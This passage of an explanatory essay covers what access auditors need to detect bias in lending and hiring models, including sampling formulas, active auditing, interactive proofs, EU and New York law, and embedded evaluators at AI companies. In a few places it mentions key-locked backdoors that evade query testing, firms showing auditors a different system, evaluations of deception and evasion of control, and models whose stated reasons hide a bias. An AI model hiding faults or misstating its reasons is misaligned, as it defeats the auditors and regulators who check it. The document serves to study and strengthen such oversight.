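In one age-biased model, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias intact, and the bias became too weak to qualify only at 0.6 or below. As *q* fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Researchers could test whether damage itself hides a bias by impairing an undamaged biased model's general abilities without changing the bias, then repeating the audit.

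## What is the least access an auditor needs?

An auditor with too little access cannot decide between two explanations, however careful the analysis. Asking for more access than a case requires is also a problem, because firms are reluctant to hand over trade secrets and personal data. The table shows the least access needed to settle each kind of case.

| What the auditor has to decide | Example | Least access |
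|---|---|---|
| Which explanation is right, if they predict different approval rates for the groups | Model 1, or a lottery with the same odds for everyone | Decisions and group membership |
| Which is right, if they predict the same group rates but different decisions on the audited records | Model 1, or a lottery that picks 70 people from group A and 40 from group B | Individual records, with inputs and decisions |
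| Which is right, if they agree on every audited record | Model 1 or Model 2 | Query access to the deployed system |
| Which is right, if they agree on every possible input | Model 1 or Model 3 | Internal access |
| Whether a factor is justified | Whether people from postcode N repay more often than others with equally steady incomes | Outcome data |

People disagree about whether the difference between Models 1 and 3 matters, so not every audit needs internal access.

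An auditor may need less access if they have reliable documentation of the model's inputs or a natural experiment such as the redrawn postcode boundary. The table is for an auditor who has neither.

The auditor needs to be able to query the deployed system, meaning everything that turns a real application into a decision. A lender that uses a language model from an AI company adds its own instructions, data and cutoff. These additions can bring out a bias, as the company descriptions did in Karvonen and Marks's tests, so testing the model alone could miss it.

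### What access to the model leaves out

An auditor with a complete copy of the model can run any application through it, but can't learn from the copy who applies. Group approval rates depend on both the model and the applicants. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on Californian data to predict who earns more than $50,000. The true gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions in California was 1 percentage point. Estimates based on people from another US state were off by about 13 points on average, and data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion about the model.

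Their solution is for the firm to run the model on its own data and release a synthetic or deliberately noisy copy of the results, which protects the people in the records. An auditor can estimate group gaps from this copy without querying the model. But a faithful copy of the lender's records would lack the same combinations that the originals lack, so the auditor could not use it to tell Model 1 from Model 2. The auditor would also have to trust the firm to produce the copy honestly.

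The model doesn't contain outcome data either, so even a full copy of Model 2 would not show whether people from postcode N are more likely to repay. The standard also has to specify which outcome to use, since labels can be biased.

### Four formal levels of access

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define levels of access mathematically. In their example, a medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes that a computer has drawn at random from the program's estimates, so that a patient with a 70% estimate "survives" in 70% of draws. The program passes if the board cannot tell which kind of outcomes it has. Formally, for every test *A* that the board can run,

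|*P*[*A*(*i*, *o*\*; *p*) = 1] − *P*[*A*(*i*, *õ*; *p*) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here *i* is a patient, *o*\* the real outcome, *õ* the drawn outcome, *p* the program and ε a small tolerance. The levels differ in what the test may use:

- No access: the files and outcomes, but not the program's estimates.
- Sample access: also the estimate for each patient in the files.
- Oracle access: also the program's estimate for any other patient the board cares to describe.
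- Code access: also the program's full code.

Suppose the program estimates a 90% chance of survival for 50 patients in a ward and a 10% chance for the other 50, when every patient's true chance is 50%. It predicts 50 survivors in total, which is about right, so a board that compares only the ward's totals would not notice the errors. With sample access, the board would see that only about half of the patients with a 90% estimate survived.

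In the lender's case, sample access corresponds to having the individual records, oracle access corresponds to query access, and code access corresponds to internal access. The match is inexact because the board has outcome data at every level of access, while the lender's auditor started with none.

The step from sample to oracle access matters most for auditors. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for any set of tests that use only samples, a fairly small program can pass them all even if it misrepresents reality. Its size grows in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/ε². If the tests can query the program, then in some situations no fairly small program can pass them all, assuming a well-studied counting problem is as hard as computer scientists believe.

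In the proof, a board uses the program's own answers to check an answer that is too hard to compute. It asks the program about several easier cases and sees whether the answers are consistent. An auditor who can query the program may therefore run much stronger tests than one who has only samples and the same computing power. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should have query access "at the very least".

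Even with access to the code, an auditor in this framework can't detect every error. For example, half of all applicants might be certain to repay and the other half certain to default, with no feasible computation able to tell from their forms who is in which half. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying would then pass every feasible test, although it is wrong about each person.

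Passing also does not show whether the program uses a legitimate factor. The score in Hardt and colleagues' Scenario I uses group membership but converts into the true chances of repayment, so outcomes drawn from those chances would look exactly like real ones at all four levels. An auditor with code access could see how the score works, but the formal test would not fail it for using group membership.

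### How many experiments reveal a causal structure?

An auditor with query access can run experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many are needed to discover every causal relation among *N* variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the worst case requires *N* − 1 experiments. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(*N*) + 1, rounded down, are enough.

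| Variables | One at a time | Any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 16 | 15 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

An experiment that randomises variable X but not variable Y shows whether X directly affects Y. One that randomises neither shows whether they are directly connected, but not necessarily in which direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about a link between them. With eight variables, the researcher can randomise variables 1 to 4 in the first experiment, 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the second, 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the third, and none in the fourth. For any two variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one but not the other, and the fourth provides the second test needed for each pair.

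"Experiment" here means a whole randomised trial with as many cases as needed, not a single query. The result also assumes no hidden variables, no skewed selection of cases and no feedback loops.

Finding out which inputs a model uses is easier than this. Within a single decision, the output cannot affect the inputs, so the auditor already knows that any link between them runs from input to output. One large experiment that randomises all 16 fields of an application independently can test all 16 links at once. The auditor has to compare combinations of fields as well as the averages for each field, because one field may affect the output only in combination with another.

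The larger numbers apply to the relations among the inputs, such as whether a job affects where someone lives. Auditors can't randomise people's jobs, but with internal access they can set a network's internal units, and 20 experiments would in principle be enough for a million units. In practice, each experiment would need an enormous number of runs, and setting half the units at random would push the activations far outside their natural range, producing the misleading results that Grant and colleagues describe.

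### How many queries an audit takes

Query access can be cheap or very expensive to use, depending on what the auditor already suspects.

| Task | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Choose between two rivals that predict approval 90% and 10% of the time on one input | 3 runs, for a 2.8% chance of error |
| Detect a 2-point gap between approval rates near 50% | About 9,800 per group |
| Find a fault that affects one input in 10,000 | About 30,000 random queries, for a 95% chance of success |

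In the first task, the auditor runs the same input three times and accepts the explanation that most of the runs support. Each run supports the wrong explanation 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if two or three runs are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. Five runs would reduce the error rate to 0.9%.

For a gap between two approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases per group is

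*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a gap between rates of 51% and 49% requires about 9,800 cases per group, while detecting one between 55% and 45% requires about 390.

Testing the same application under two names is much more efficient, because only pairs with different decisions provide evidence. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, its decisions differed in 5.8% of pairs, and the gap was 2.12 points. At those rates, about 1,000 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

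The formula also shows why it is harder to test whether a factor is justified than whether the model uses it. A single constructed application was enough to show which feature the model used. But suppose 90% of borrowers with steady incomes in postcode N repay, and the auditor wants to know whether the rate elsewhere is as low as 85%. The lender would have to make about 680 loans in each area and wait until the borrowers repaid or defaulted.

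For a rare fault, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of random queries as

*m* = ln(1/η)/ε

where ε is the share of inputs with the fault and η is the accepted chance of missing it. With ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.05, this is 3.0/0.0001, or about 30,000. Choosing each query in light of earlier answers does not help if the fault could be anywhere and the answers give no hint of its location. Srivastava proves that *m* queries then have at most an *mε* chance of hitting it, so 1,000 queries would find this fault at most 10% of the time.

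Test inputs may also differ from those the system receives in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers test mostly on clear roads and a customer drives only in snow. If a fault affects a share δ of real inputs and raises the error rate by *L* when it occurs, then in the worst case any estimate of the real error rate from *m* random test inputs is off, on average, by at least

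(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>

Suppose the fault affects one test input in 10,000 but 20% of real inputs, and always causes an error. After 1,000 test queries, the estimate would still be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

Srivastava also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can have a fault that nobody without a secret key could find in feasible time by querying the model. An auditor with query access can therefore decide between two named explanations but is not guaranteed to discover an unknown one. Srivastava argues that such cases require other safeguards, including interpretability methods and monitoring of the system in use. In the paper's analysis of internal access, the auditor can also sample inputs from real use, so the better results do not come from internal access alone.

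An auditor who knows the rival hypotheses needs far fewer queries to test them. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses people who live on houseboats, who make up one in 10,000 applicants. A random search would take about 30,000 queries, but an auditor who had received a complaint from one of these people could submit a few applications that differ only in the type of home.

A list of possible causes also helps. Suppose an approved application and a refused one differ in 16 fields, and the auditor knows that exactly one of them determines the decision. The auditor copies eight of the refused application's values into the approved one. If the decision changes, the field is among those eight; otherwise, it is among the other eight. Halving the list each time identifies the field in four queries. Tools that inspect a model's internals can suggest what to test, as a sparse autoencoder did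 for one of the AuditBench models.

### Audits that choose their queries

Even without a specific suspicion, an auditor can reduce the cost of measuring a group gap by choosing informative inputs. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, do this with a method called BAFA. It measures how well a model ranks cases in each group, for example how often a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The gap is the difference between the groups' figures. The method has four steps:

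1. Query the audited model on a small starting set of texts that covers all the groups.
2. Train two substitute models that approximately reproduce every score so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest.
3. Query the audited model on the texts where the two substitutes disagree most.
4. Repeat until the two gaps are close enough, and report the midpoint.

This is nearly Basse and Bojinov's definition of identifiability turned into a procedure.

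Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on a toxicity classifier they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's professions from biographies. The table compares the method with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group.

| Audited model | Target error | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
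| Toxicity classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving was largest for the toxicity classifier, which had a severe gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an audit with an error of 0.05 could not establish that it existed. Both audits used a pool of about 50,000 texts whose correct label and group the researchers already knew. Collecting that information could cost a real auditor more than the queries.

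BAFA measures a gap without explaining it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) deliberately separates measuring from explaining. Its method learns how a model's decisions differ between groups without trying to reconstruct the model. In the experiments, it could estimate the gap accurately while several different models could still have produced the same answers.

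Ajarra and Basu see this as an advantage, since a firm can submit to an audit without giving away its model. But an auditor still couldn't tell whether the model relies on a legitimate factor or a learned bias. The method does identify the kinds of input for which the gap is largest, which could suggest a hypothesis to test with altered applications.

### Letting the firm do most of the work

A firm usually has far more resources than its auditor, and interactive proofs offer a way to use them without trusting the firm. In such a proof, a well-resourced party tries to convince a checker, who asks questions that would probably expose a false claim. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, apply the idea to statistical claims about models. The simplest version works as follows:

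1. The firm claims that its model has some property at a certain rate, for example that it approves 55% of applicants.
2. The auditor picks a random set of cases, with a size proportional to 1/*g*², where *g* is the margin between an acceptable and an unacceptable error in the claim.
3. The firm runs the model on all of these cases and reports every result.
4. The auditor checks that the results average out to the claimed rate, then independently checks a random selection of them, with a size proportional to 1/*g*.

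To shift the average by 2 points, the firm would have to misreport at least 2% of the results. By the formula for rare faults, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one false result. Detecting a 2-point error without the firm's help would take thousands of evaluations. Couteau and colleagues prove that any protocol of this kind needs at least about 1/*g* checks by the auditor.

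Comparing the approval rates of two groups takes four such claims: for each group, the share of all cases that belong to it and the share that belong to it and are approved. Small groups require more checks. If people have to judge the outputs, the margin must also be more than twice the average disagreement between the firm's judges and the auditor's. If the judges disagree by 1 point on average, the auditor could not verify a claim to within 2 points.

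The method can cover altered inputs as well as group rates, because the properties Couteau and colleagues consider include how often a prediction changes when the input does. A lender could claim that changing only the postcode never alters a decision. The true rate of altered decisions is zero for Model 1, and 100% for Model 2 if every change is into or out of postcode N.

The amount of work depends on where the cases come from. If they come from a real population, the auditor still has to collect about 1/*g*² of them, although the firm does most of the evaluation. If a public program generates them from an unpredictable number, such as a lottery result, the firm can evaluate the set once and any number of auditors can check that evaluation with little work. But the certificate then describes the model's behaviour on synthetic applicants, who may differ from real ones as much as Utah's residents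 differ from California's.

These guarantees assume that the firm committed to one model before the audit. A firm may show auditors a different system from the one it uses, so an auditor needs to verify that they are the same. For instance, the auditor can have the firm register a cryptographic fingerprint of the model in advance, and can check that the audited version reproduces logged decisions.

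### What the law provides

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, then divides each rate by that of the most selected category. If an employer selected 70% of one group and 40% of another, the second group's ratio would be 40/70, or 0.57.

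This calculation needs only decisions and group membership. Models 1 and 2 would both get a ratio of 0.57, so the required audit could not tell which one an employer used. The law also sets no minimum ratio. It makes gaps public, which can prompt further investigation, but leaves open what the tool responds to and whether that is justified.

The European Union's AI Act allows more access to high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring and recruitment. Under Article 74, national market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

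The Act therefore treats code as a last resort, much as the access table does. But a neural network's source code does not determine its behaviour, since the same code with different weights could produce either Model 1 or Model 2. An authority that had to tell Model 1 from Model 3 would also need the weights.

The powers in Article 74 belong to public authorities, not to applicants or outside researchers. Ajarra and Basu point to Article 86 of the Act, which entitles people to an explanation when an AI system denies them a loan. A lender's explanation is weaker evidence than a test, because a model's stated reasons can leave out a bias, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's study.

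The EU's Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, so it would apply to a social network that shows job advertisements but not to an ordinary lender. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. Regulators can also require them to explain how their algorithms work, and approved researchers can request data to study risks to society. For job advertisements, this data could include user information that advertisers never see. However, it records only what the algorithm did, and may still lack the combination that would separate two explanations.

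### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI companies have offered outsiders deeper access than these laws guarantee to independent researchers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

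METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) five days after the announcement, but carried out the review under the earlier, much narrower terms. The review was based solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026, with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement in detail:

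- For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer.
- They can also read selected internal evaluations, safety documentation and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.
- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
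- OpenAI can request the redaction of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The published terms don't mention weights or activations. If the lender's model were included, an auditor with this access could tell Model 1 from Model 2, but probably not from Model 3.

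Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes broader terms, under which a team of six will spend four months examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. The team will work within agreed limits, which it may explain publicly.

Critics compare the pilot programme with a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not fulfil the promise.

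Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for having evaluators present during development, because testing only the finished model misses risks that arise earlier and risks that depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A fairness auditor with the same access could examine training records, which might settle what Model 3's stored activation represents.

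The pilots that Transluce and Apollo Research describe concern deception and attempts to evade control, not the treatment of different groups. Extending them to fairness would help with biases in the general model. The lender's auditor would still need access to the lender, because an AI company that supplies the underlying model does not normally have the lender's cutoff, its repayment records, or a list of its applicants with their group membership.
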